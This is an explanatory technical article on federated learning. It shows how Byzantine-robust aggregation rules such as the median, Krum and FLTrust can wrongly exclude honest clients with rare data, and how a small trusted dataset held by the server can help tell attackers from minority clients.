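# Trusted data at the server: telling attackers from honest minority clients in federated learning

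## Why do defences against attackers also exclude honest clients with rare data?

In federated learning, many parties train one machine learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. The parties are called clients, and may be phones, banks or hospitals. A central server sends out the current model, each client improves it on its own data, and the server combines the results. This suits hospitals because few have enough patients to train a reliable diagnostic model alone, and data-protection rules stop them from pooling their records.

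In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and a single dishonest client can ruin the shared model. Since about 2017, researchers have designed rules that limit or discard contributions that differ too much from the rest. These rules can also exclude honest clients with rare data, because their contributions differ from the rest too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), an early survey, noted a potential tension between methods for privacy, fairness and robustness. One response is to give the server a small sample of trusted data for checking what the clients send.

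### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w^{t-1}$ to the clients. Client $i$ trains on its own $m_i$ records, arrives at new parameters $w_i^t$, and returns the difference $\Delta_i = w_i^t - w^{t-1}$, which is its update. The server then combines the $n$ updates. In plain averaging (FedAvg, the original algorithm) it computes

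$$w^t = w^{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \Delta_i ,$$

where the weight $p_i$ is either the client's share of all the records or simply $1/n$. The server repeats this until the model stops improving.

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all, through malice or fault. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) lets such a client's update take an arbitrary value. The definition covers a miscalibrated scanner as well as a saboteur. Deliberate attacks are called poisoning. An attacker can poison its data, for example by swapping the labels before it trains, or tamper with the update directly, for example by reversing its sign. A backdoor is a subtler kind of poisoning that overall accuracy doesn't reveal, because the model works normally except on inputs with some feature the attacker chose, where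 it gives the answer the attacker wants.

What the server would like to compute is the average over the honest clients alone. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) writes the goal as

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{H}} \ell_k(w),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients and $\ell_k$ is the loss of the model on client $k$'s data. The server knows neither which clients are Byzantine nor how many there are, only (by assumption) that they number $f < n/2$. At one half or more the problem has no solution, since nothing marks out the honest camp. The sum runs over every honest client, including those with odd data. A rule that drops an honest minority client therefore misses the stated target, even if no attacker is present.

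### The standard robust rules

Plain averaging offers no protection, because an attacker can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough vector. Robust aggregation replaces the average with something harder to move. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for experiments with robust aggregation, credits Blanchard and colleagues (2017) and Yin and colleagues (2018) with formalising the problem. The rules from those two papers are still the usual baselines.

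The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value among the clients:

$$[\mathrm{med}]_j = \mathrm{median}(\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}).$$

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It throws away the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the $n-2f$ that remain. Krum looks at whole updates instead. For each client it adds up the squared distances to the nearest $n-f-2$ other updates,

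$$s(i) = \sum_{k \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_k \rVert^2 ,$$

with $N_i$ standing for those neighbours, and it outputs the one update with the lowest score. It needs $n \ge 2f+3$ clients. Multi-Krum, a gentler version, averages the $n-f$ updates with the lowest scores.

These defences all assume, as *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) states explicitly, that Byzantine updates lie further from the honest ones than the honest ones lie from each other. That would be reasonable if every client drew its data from the same source, but in practice clients' data differ. One common difference is label skew, in which the classes occur in different proportions from client to client while the examples within a class are alike. For example, one client may have mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly cats, so their honest updates point in different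 directions.

### Ten clients

A small example shows where the assumption fails. Suppose the model has two parameters and ten clients of equal weight, each of which sends a proposed direction for moving the parameters. Seven majority clients send (1, 0). Two honest minority clients, the only ones with data from a particular class, send (0, 1). One attacker wants the model to fail on that class and sends (0, -1).

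The server should move the model by (0.78, 0.22), the average of the nine honest updates. With the median, it moves the model by (1, 0) instead. The values for the first parameter are seven ones and three zeros, so their median is 1. The values for the second are one -1, seven zeros and two ones, so their median is 0. The result is the same as if the minority clients had not taken part. Removing the attacker doesn't help, because the median of the nine honest updates is also (1, 0). If the update directions stay the same in every round, the model never learns the rare class.

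The server also cannot tell the minority clients from the attacker by their distance from the median. The points (0, 1) and (0, -1) are both √2, about 1.41, from the median at (1, 0), so any distance threshold that admits the minority clients also admits the attacker.

Plain averaging does better against this mild attacker. It gives (0.7, 0.1), which lies 0.14 from the honest mean, compared with 0.31 for the median. But if the attacker sent (-17, -2) instead, the plain average would move to (-1, 0) and reverse the training, while the median would stay at (1, 0). The server gets this protection by accepting some error in every round, even when there is no attack, and that error mostly affects the minority clients.

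The other rules depend on how many attackers the server assumes:

| Rule | Assumes 1 attacker | Assumes 2 | Assumes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.75, 0.125) | (0.83, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Krum | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Multi-Krum | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.875, 0.125) | (1, 0) |

If the server correctly assumes one attacker, Multi-Krum recovers the honest mean exactly, because the two minority clients' updates match and each scores 12 against the attacker's 14. If a second attacker joins and also sends (0, -1), the attackers' updates match too, and with eleven clients and two assumed attackers, all four outlying clients score 12. A lone minority client would score the same as a lone attacker. A cautious server that assumes three attackers when there is only one loses the minority's contribution under every rule in the table.

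A false rejection occurs when a defence excludes an honest client or gives it almost no weight. The median does this to both minority clients.

### Evidence from hospitals and benchmarks

Real updates have thousands or millions of coordinates and change from round to round, so two-dimensional arithmetic shows only that the failure is possible. The most detailed evidence that it happens comes from medicine. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three datasets that keep the real division of patients between institutions: heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions, and skin lesions in the six centres of Fed-ISIC2019. Most earlier tests had used 20 to 100 artificial clients. Malkani included clean runs, in which every hospital is honest but the server still defends against one supposed attacker, and measured each hospital's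 influence on the result as a ratio to its nominal share, where 1 means no discount.

The most extreme result is from Fed-ISIC2019, where one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. Under a median weighted by sample size, the other five centres had a relative influence of 0.00 to 0.01, even without an attack. A weighted median sorts the values and picks the one at which the accumulated weight reaches one half. If one client has more than half of the weight, that value is always its own, so the large centre's update became the whole aggregate. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging. The five centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation.

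This is false rejection on a large scale, but the five centres lost their influence because a sixth was large, not because their data were rare. The unweighted rules are more relevant to rare data. Malkani found that four of them gave less influence to hospitals whose updates lay further from the aggregate: the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median (which minimises the sum of distances to all the updates) and centered clipping (which shortens updates that are too far from a reference point). On the heart data, the most distant updates came from Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, and these rules cut its influence to between 0.49 and 0.66.

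On the other two datasets the pattern was reversed. The small centres were close to the aggregate and larger ones were further away, so a small client is not necessarily an unusual one. The unweighted median cut the dominant skin centre to 0.48 of its share and raised the smallest to more than 1.5 times its share. On the breast cancer data, Krum chose the update from Canada, which was the smallest region and had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply, and the quality of the model's risk ranking fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

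Reducing a client's influence does not always do harm. On the heart data, the unweighted median halved Switzerland's influence but still did better than unweighted averaging, both on average (72.8% against 70.9%) and for the worst-served hospital (69.8% against 66.6%). Unweighted centered clipping barely reduced performance on any of the three datasets. These results come from a single-author preprint that used only linear models, and the correlation between distance and influence on the heart data is based on four hospitals. The weighted-median result is more certain than the others because it follows from the definition of the rule and would hold for any model.

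Touat and Bouchenak reported the problem earlier, in *Towards Robust and Bias-Free Federated Learning* (2023). Their experiments indicated that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly data from minority groups. Malkani describes the finding as demographic unfairness on tabular benchmarks, which differs from a hospital losing accuracy on medical images.

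*On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) extends the observation to images. It compared six robust methods on three vision datasets, in a network where clients exchange updates with their neighbours instead of a central server. Even without attacks, all six made the model less fair between groups than weighted averaging did, to varying degrees. The paper attributes this to the methods treating statistical deviation as a sign of hostility. The loss of fairness may not be the same size with a central server, since each client in a decentralised network combines only a handful of updates.

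Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, argue that fairness and robustness inherently conflict in federated learning. Fair methods give more weight to clients with uncommon data. One method weights each client by its loss raised to a power, so clients the model serves badly count for more. Robust methods remove these same clients, so a server that applies both kinds of method is unlikely to get the full benefit of either. Rance and Svoboda accept that on some tasks a robust method can be tuned to make the unfairness negligible, but they know of no method for which this works on every task. They do not claim that such a method is impossible, and their position fits the hospital results, where centered clipping did almost no harm. They also acknowledge that Wang and colleagues made a similar point in 2020 in work on a backdoor attack.

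Differences between clients' data also help the attacker. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, found that as clients' data diverged, models became more biased and easier to attack, and that these effects could be much more severe than the loss of accuracy. This is partly because malicious updates are harder to spot when honest updates vary widely. An attack called A Little Is Enough sets each coordinate to the honest mean minus a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, so the attacker can push further without standing out when honest clients disagree more. Label skew makes a minority client look like an attacker, as *FLARE* (2025) also observes of clients with unique or rare data. It also makes real attackers harder to detect, which gives the server's operator a reason to tighten the rule, and that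 would hurt the minority client further.

### Three things called a minority

Papers on this subject use "minority" and "rare" to mean at least three different things, and a method that protects clients who are rare in one sense may not protect those who are rare in another.

A class is rare if few examples of it exist anywhere in the federation, whereas a client is unusual if its data differ from other clients' data. *RAB2-DEF* (2024), which proposes a defence meant to spare unusual clients, calls them "poor clients" and includes those with skewed labels or skewed features. Clients can be unusual even when no class is rare, as when ten clients each hold a different digit in equal numbers. A class can also be rare without making any client unusual, for example if every hospital sees two cases a year of the same disease. A rule that compares clients would then have no reason to exclude a hospital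 because of those cases, though the model may still learn the disease badly.

A demographic minority is a group of people defined by an attribute such as race or sex. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) distinguish fairness between such groups from fairness between clients, and point out that one client may hold data from several groups. A city hospital with patients of every background, for example, can send an ordinary update. Excluding clients therefore harms a demographic group mainly when the group is concentrated in a few clients, as when one clinic serves most of a small community. *FeDa4Fair* (2026) reports, using face images, that a model can pass a fairness check over the whole federation and still be unfair to clients whose data centre on one minority group.

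In the ten-client example, only the two minority clients hold the rare class, so the example combines a rare class with unusual clients. It includes no demographic information. Malkani measured accuracy at each hospital, which tests for harm to clients, while the decentralised vision study measured fairness between groups. Neither result can substitute for the other, and neither directly shows how well a model recognises a rare class.

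### How the average hides it

Most evaluations of robust rules would not notice a false rejection. The benchmark in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), for example, scores Byzantine defences by test accuracy under attack and by how far that falls below the accuracy of an honest federation. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum,

$$A = \sum_c q_c r_c ,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the test data and $r_c$ is its recall, the fraction of its examples that the model gets right. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the test set and its recall collapses from 90% to zero. Accuracy falls by 0.9 points. A reader would put that down to noise, or to the normal price of a defence. Some later studies therefore report the maximum recall drop, the largest fall for any single class.

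Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, helps reveal harm to rare classes but can still hide harm to a client. In the clean runs on Fed-ISIC2019, unweighted Multi-Krum gave no influence to an honest centre with 9.7% of the data. Balanced accuracy fell by only 1.6 points overall compared with unweighted averaging, but by 7.0 points for the worst-served centre, from 43.8% to 36.8%. With the weighted median on the heart data, the average fell by half a point, but the worst-served hospital lost 4.2 points and Switzerland had no influence. Separate test sets for each hospital let Malkani detect these losses. A server in an ordinary deployment has no such test sets and receives only the updates.

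## What can trusted data tell the server that the updates cannot?

The server cannot tell from the updates alone which unusual clients are honest, as the ten-client example shows. So far, the two clients that send (0, 1) have been honest holders of a rare class, and the one that sends (0, -1) has been an attacker. Call this world A. In world B, the client that sends (0, -1) is honest and holds a different rare class, whose examples pull the second parameter down, and the two that send (0, 1) are attackers who want the model to fail on that class. The server receives the same ten updates in both worlds.

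The honest mean is (0.78, 0.22) in world A, as before, and (0.875, -0.125) in world B. These points are 0.36 apart. A rule that uses only the updates gives the same output in both worlds, so its error must be at least 0.18 in one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the output's average distances to the two means still add up to at least 0.36.

The safest output is the midpoint, (0.83, 0.05), which is wrong by 0.18 in both worlds. It barely moves the second parameter, so the model learns little about the rare class. Multi-Krum, set for one attacker, has no error in world A but is wrong by 0.36 in world B.

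A server that knew there was only one attacker could rule out world B, but not a world in which one of the two (0, 1) clients is the attacker and everyone else is honest. The honest mean would then be (0.78, 0), which is 0.22 from the mean in world A, so an error of at least 0.11 remains. Watching for more rounds doesn't help if the attackers keep behaving like honest clients.

### Lower bounds when clients differ

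Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their proof uses a model with a single parameter $x$ and a disputed group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the clients. The loss of each disputed client is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{\beta}}x$, and the loss of every other client is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$. If the disputed clients are honest, the average loss is lowest at $x = \zeta\sqrt{\beta}/\mu$. If they are attackers acting as if they had such data, the honest average is lowest at $x = 0$. An algorithm sees the same functions in both cases and returns the same $x$, so in one case it is at least $\zeta\sqrt{\beta}/(2\mu)$ from the right answer. There, the honest average loss $\ell$ satisfies

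$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\beta\zeta^2}{4}, \qquad \ell(x) - \ell^* \ge \frac{\beta\zeta^2}{8\mu}.$$

(The paper's appendix has 4 instead of 8 in the second bound, but this slip doesn't affect the theorem, which holds up to a constant.) Here $\zeta^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, so it limits how much honest clients differ. The theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with curvature of at least $\mu$. Neural networks are harder to train, so the restriction to these losses is no reason to expect a smaller error for them. More computation doesn't reduce the error either.

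The bound no longer applies if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then vanish at the same point, so honest updates shrink during training and an attacker that keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the exact optimum in this case, and argue that large models usually satisfy the condition. Their proof also requires the honest clients' disagreement to be at most $B^2$ times the squared length of the mean gradient, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\beta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. With one attacker in ten and $c = 1$, $B^2$ must be below 0.17. The honest updates in world A have a ratio of 0.53, which is above this limit. The constant 60 is probably loose, but the guarantee still suits mild differences between clients better than rare classes.

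Differences between clients also reduce the number of attackers that any algorithm can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allow the disagreement to grow with the honest mean gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla \ell_k(w) - \nabla \ell_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \ell_{\mathcal{H}}(w) \rVert^2 .$$

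For smooth, strongly convex honest losses with $G > 0$, they prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad\text{and then the error is at least}\quad \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

The limit is the usual one half when $B = 0$ and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. One experiment on handwritten digits had ten honest clients that each held a single digit. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, even though the server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours.

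The proof's construction shows why a large honest majority doesn't help. Two groups of $f$ clients have steep losses with minima in different places, and either group might be the attackers. The other $n-2f$ clients have almost flat losses, so their data contain almost no information about which group is honest. The same is true of the seven majority clients in the running example, who all send zero for the second parameter. The attackers only need to be as numerous as the honest clients who hold the rare class, who may be very few.

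*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) gives a corresponding condition for label skew: if each client holds one class, every class must have more than $f$ honest holders. World A meets this condition, with two honest holders and one attacker. With a second attacker, it no longer does, and Multi-Krum can no longer separate the two sides. A server that knew the condition held, and that there was at most one attacker, could conclude that the lone (0, -1) client was attacking, since every other explanation leaves some class with a single honest holder. But by the same reasoning, the server would mistake an honest hospital for an attacker if it were the only one to treat some disease.

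These results assume that every client takes part in every round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, study the more usual case, where the server samples some clients each round and each takes $K$ local training steps. Their guarantee still contains an error proportional to the assumed share of attackers in the sample times $(\sigma^2/K + \zeta^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a client's gradients. More local steps reduce the noise term but not $\zeta^2$. Bucketing, which averages random groups of updates before applying a robust rule, makes the rule's inputs more alike on average, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that in the worst case bucketing multiplies the share of attackers among those inputs by the group size.

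### A few verified points

Trusted data give the server information that attackers cannot fake. The theory behind this comes from statistics. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which a share $\alpha$ of the points come from the distribution of interest and the rest may be anything. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the fake half could be a shifted copy of the real half, and no method could tell which half was real. The paper therefore lets the algorithm return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable learning.

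A short list can be enough because fake points that resemble the real ones shift the estimate only slightly, while those that differ form separate clusters. The data can contain only about $1/\alpha$ clusters as large as the real one. For estimating a mean, Charikar and his co-authors achieve an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the spread of the real data.

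In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a few verified points, which are known to come from the distribution of interest. It needs on the order of $\log m$ of them to choose among $m$ candidate answers, because the chance that a wrong candidate fits them better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of verified points. The untrusted data supply the candidates, so the verified sample can be far smaller than if the learner had to find the answer from it alone.

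In the running example, the candidates are the honest means of worlds A and B. Suppose the server has one trusted record of a rare class and computes the direction in which that record would move the model. The direction is (0, 1) in world A and (0, -1) in world B, so the server can tell which world it is in. A record of the common class gives (1, 0) in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them. If the clients in world A hold equal amounts of data and the server draws ten trusted records at random from the honest clients' pooled data, the chance that none is from the rare class is (7/9)¹⁰, or about 8%. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the chance of drawing none is 37% even with 100 records.

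Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the reliable share can be. In their model, each reviewer answers yes or no about $r$ random items out of $n$, and a share $\alpha$ of the reviewers are reliable, with an error rate of $p$ per answer. The true answers for a constant number of items, which does not grow with $n$, are enough to recover nearly all the rest, provided that

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

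With ten answers per reviewer and no errors, the threshold is 1/1024. Any set of $r$ items has $2^r$ possible combinations of answers, and above the threshold the correct combination appears in more than a $1/2^r$ share of the reviews. The algorithm can therefore rule out any combination that appears less often, and at least one always does. Applying this to every set of items leaves a few groups of similar solutions, and the verified answers pick out the right one. At the threshold, the unreliable reviewers can make every combination equally common, so the dataset may contain no information. With $n$ items, the method needs more than $n^r$ reviewers, which is 10²⁰ for 100 items and ten answers each.

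More recently, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked how accurate the best answer on the list can be. For Gaussian data with equal spread in every direction, they show that a list of

$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates can contain one within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, and that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. About $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points then suffice to find a mean that accurate, however many dimensions the data have, whereas trusted points alone would have to grow in number with the dimension. That is encouraging for models with millions of parameters. But the algorithm also needs at least $e^L$ untrusted points. With $\alpha = 1/4$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the hidden constant set to 1, $L$ is about 2,200 and $e^L$ has more than 900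 digits, so the result shows what is possible rather than what a server could run.

The main difficulty in applying these theorems to federated learning is that the verified points define which data count as good. Meister and Valiant give the example of a company that wants to know what students think of its products. It pays a few students for verified answers and uses them to extract student opinion from a survey of the general public. The other respondents answered honestly, but the method can ignore their answers. An honest minority client would be in the same position if the server's trusted sample came only from majority data. The theorems' guarantees would then cover the server's estimate of what the majority needs, even if the server discarded the minority's data.

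The theorems also treat each untrusted point as an independent draw from one distribution. In federated learning, the untrusted points are whole updates, so a verified point would be the update of a randomly chosen client known to be honest. A server with a small trusted sample instead has individual records, from which it usually computes one reference update. This difference matters little if clients' data are alike, but with label skew, the reference update may not resemble any honest client's update.

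### Weighting clients by their distance from a reference

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, work with whole sources instead of single points, which is closer to federated learning. The learner has a small reference dataset $T$ and $N$ sources of unknown quality, and measures the discrepancy between source $i$ and the reference as

$$d(i,T) = \sup_{h} \lvert \epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h) \rvert ,$$

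where $\epsilon_i(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on source $i$ and the supremum runs over all the models under consideration. A source has a large discrepancy if some model does well on it and badly on the reference, or the reverse. Suppose the learner gives source $i$, with $m_i$ records, the weight $p_i$, and trains a model $\hat h$ on the weighted data. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

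$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + 4\sum_i p_i R_i + 2\sum_i p_i\, d(i,T) + 6M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{m_i}} .$$

Here $h^*$ is the best available model for the target, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $R_i$ measures how easily the models fit random noise. The $R_i$ are much the same for every source, so the algorithm ignores them and chooses the weights that minimise

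$$\sum_i p_i\, d(i,T) + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{m_i}} .$$

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference. The second favours spreading the weight over many records, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

This method compares each source with the reference rather than with the other sources, so it makes no assumption about how many are corrupt. By contrast, *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) uses discrepancy without a reference dataset. Its algorithm accepts a source only if it is close to at least half of the others, so a minority client whose data differ enough from the majority's would fail the test.

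The weighting can also exclude honest minority clients even when the reference represents them perfectly. Suppose the nine honest clients of world A have 100 records each, and the reference has the right mixture, 7/9 common and 2/9 rare. The loss is the error rate. A model that always predicts the common class has an error rate of 0 on a majority client's data, 1 on a minority client's data and 2/9 on the reference. Ignoring sampling error, the discrepancies are therefore 0.22 for majority clients and 0.78 for minority clients. Minimising the formula then gives the two minority clients zero weight for any $\lambda$ below 14.7, which includes the value of about 4.4 implied by the theorem at 95% confidence.

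The false rejection happens because the formula assesses each client separately. The nine clients, weighted equally, together match the reference exactly, but no client with a single class can match it alone. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the reference data. This could help here, because a model that failed on the rare class would have a high error on a representative reference, but raising $\lambda$ also gives more weight to corrupt sources. They aimed to suppress data that are "corrupted or irrelevant" to the target, which does not require distinguishing a dishonest source from an honest but unusual one.

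When clients keep their data private, the learner can send them the reference data and let them compute their own discrepancies, or it can estimate each discrepancy by repeatedly asking the client for gradients. A Byzantine client can lie in either case, or answer the test honestly and poison its later updates. Konstantinov and Lampert propose trusted hardware to ensure that clients carry out the computation correctly, but this doesn't prove that the data are genuine.

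### Attackers that copy honest clients

Trusted data cannot expose an attacker that sends exactly what an honest client would send. In the mimic attack, designed by Karimireddy and colleagues, all the attackers copy one honest client. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them attackers. When clients held different digits, accuracy was 37.3% with Krum, 64.3% with the median and 78.9% with the geometric median, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging. When clients held similar data, all of these stayed above 90%. The copies do the most damage to rules that look for a typical update, because they make one client's data look more typical than it is.

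Plain averaging suffers less because copying can shift the average only in proportion to the number of copies. Bao and He use this to define the best robustness that a rule can hope for under label skew. Let $\beta$ be the share of attackers, $q_{\mathcal{H}}$ the average class distribution of the honest clients, and $q_{\mathcal{B}}$ that of the clients the attackers copy. A rule that keeps every honest-looking client trains on the mixture $(1-\beta)q_{\mathcal{H}} + \beta q_{\mathcal{B}}$, which differs from the honest distribution by

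$$\beta\,\lVert q_{\mathcal{B}} - q_{\mathcal{H}} \rVert_1 \le 2\beta .$$

The resulting gradient error is of order $\beta$. They call it inevitable because a rule that adds no bias when everyone is honest has to keep the copies too.

In world A, if the attacker copies a minority client and sends (0, 1), the average becomes (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.11 from the honest mean. If it copies a majority client, the error is only 0.03. A trusted record of the rare class would not help the server here, since it would support all three clients that send (0, 1).

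A larger trusted sample could reduce even this error if it had the right classes in the right proportions. By copying a minority client, the attacker raises the apparent share of the rare class from 22% to 30%. The server could estimate the true share from a random sample of 100 records from the honest clients' pooled data, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It could then adjust the weight of each group of clients to match, if it knew which class each client held.

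## How does the server judge updates by their direction against one reference update?

The simplest way to use a trusted sample is to treat the server as one more client. The server trains the current model on the sample to get a reference update, then weights each client's update by its similarity to the reference. An honest minority client's weight depends on how the server measures similarity and on which classes the trusted sample contains.

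### Accepting gradients close to the reference

An early rule of this kind comes from Cao and Lai (2019), in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. In each round, the server computes a gradient $g_0$ from a small clean dataset and accepts client $i$'s gradient $g_i$ if

$$\lVert g_i - g_0 \rVert \le \xi \lVert g_0 \rVert .$$

The server then averages the accepted gradients with its own, weighting each by the number of records used to compute it. A smaller constant $\xi$ makes the test stricter, which limits what attackers can do but rejects more honest clients.

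Suppose the trusted sample in the ten-client example has the same mix of classes as the honest clients. The reference is then (0.78, 0.22), with length 0.81. The majority clients' updates are 0.39 reference lengths away from it, the minority clients' 1.36 and the attacker's 1.79. Any $\xi$ between 1.36 and 1.79 therefore accepts every honest client and rejects the attacker.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover values that large. For a smooth, strongly convex loss with its minimum at $w^*$, it states that with high probability

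$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{4\eta(1+\xi)\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta_1$ is a sampling error that falls as the trusted sample grows. The distance shrinks only if $\rho$ is positive. Working through the formula for $\rho$ shows that this requires $\xi < \mu/(2L)$, where $\mu$ and $L$ bound the curvature of the loss from below and above, so $\xi$ must be less than one half. Every accepted gradient then lies within 30 degrees of the reference, while the minority clients' updates are 74 degrees away from it. The guarantee holds only for settings that exclude them.

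This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that all records are independent draws from one distribution. In Cao and Lai's setting, the server divides a dataset among many machines, so the machines hold similar data and there are no minority clients to protect. They also note that their bound is no tighter than the one for training on the trusted sample alone, because it has to cover the case in which every client is an attacker. If the number of attackers is known to be at most $p$, the server can keep only the $n-p$ closest of the accepted gradients, which improves the bound. In the example, a server with $p$ cautiously set to three would again drop both minority clients.

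### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust* (a different Cao), replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded weight. The server trains on the trusted sample in the same way as the clients train on their data, which gives the reference update $\Delta_0$. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference, and sets negative values to zero. The result is the trust score:

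$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

Next, the server rescales every update to the length of the reference, and finally it averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

The server adds this vector, multiplied by a learning rate, to the model. It never needs to know how many attackers there are.

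Cao and colleagues tested whether each step was needed by removing it. The table gives the resulting error rates on handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers. The Trim attack, optimised against the trimmed mean and the median, pushes the aggregate opposite to its correct direction. The Scaling attack plants a backdoor and multiplies the poisoned update by the number of clients. The adaptive attack targets FLTrust.

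| Variant | No attack | Trim | Scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative cosines kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reference included in the average | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Trusted sample alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |

The cut-off at zero matters most. Without it, an update with a negative cosine gets a negative weight, which reverses the update and reduces the total that the server divides by. The error rises to 0.28 even without an attack, probably because some honest updates have negative cosines too.

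Rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a very long update, as the Scaling attack does. It also lengthens short updates, because Cao and colleagues expect these to come mostly from honest clients. The evidence that lengthening helps is slight, since rescaling only the long updates raises the error by at most 0.01. Rescaling can also reduce a minority client's influence. If the model works badly for a client, that client's updates may be longer than others' and would count for more under plain averaging.

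The server leaves its own trusted update out of the average. Including it with the full trust score of 1 made the results worse, and under the adaptive attack the model failed completely. The reference update comes from only 100 examples, which are enough to suggest a direction but too few to train on, since training on them alone gave an error of 0.21.

### The ten clients under FLTrust

In the ten-client example, the weights depend on the mix of classes in the trusted sample:

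| Trusted sample | Direction of the reference | Weight of the two minority clients | Weight of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the honest clients | (7, 2) | 7.5% | 0 |
| Common class only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of both classes | (1, 1) | 22% | 0 |

With the representative sample, the trust score is 0.96 for a majority client, 0.27 for a minority client and zero for the attacker. The sample also settles the case that updates alone could not. In world B, the lone client that sends (0, -1) is honest and the two that send (0, 1) are attackers. A representative reference points along (7, -1), so the attackers get zero weight and the honest client gets some.

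But the minority's weight is only a third of its fair share of 22%, because its small size counts twice. There are few minority clients, and each has a low score because the reference consists mostly of common-class data. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the honest clients and its updates are at right angles to everyone else's, its weight is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}.$$

A group with 10% of the honest clients gets 1.2% of the weight, and a group with 1% gets 0.01%. The second group is falsely rejected under the definition used here, even though the server's sample represented it perfectly. Real updates usually have something in common, which raises a minority client's score, so these figures are close to a worst case for honest clients whose updates don't oppose the reference.

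When the trusted sample contains only the common class, the updates from the minority clients and the attacker are at right angles to the reference update. All three get a score of zero, and the server moves the model by (1, 0), as it would with the median.

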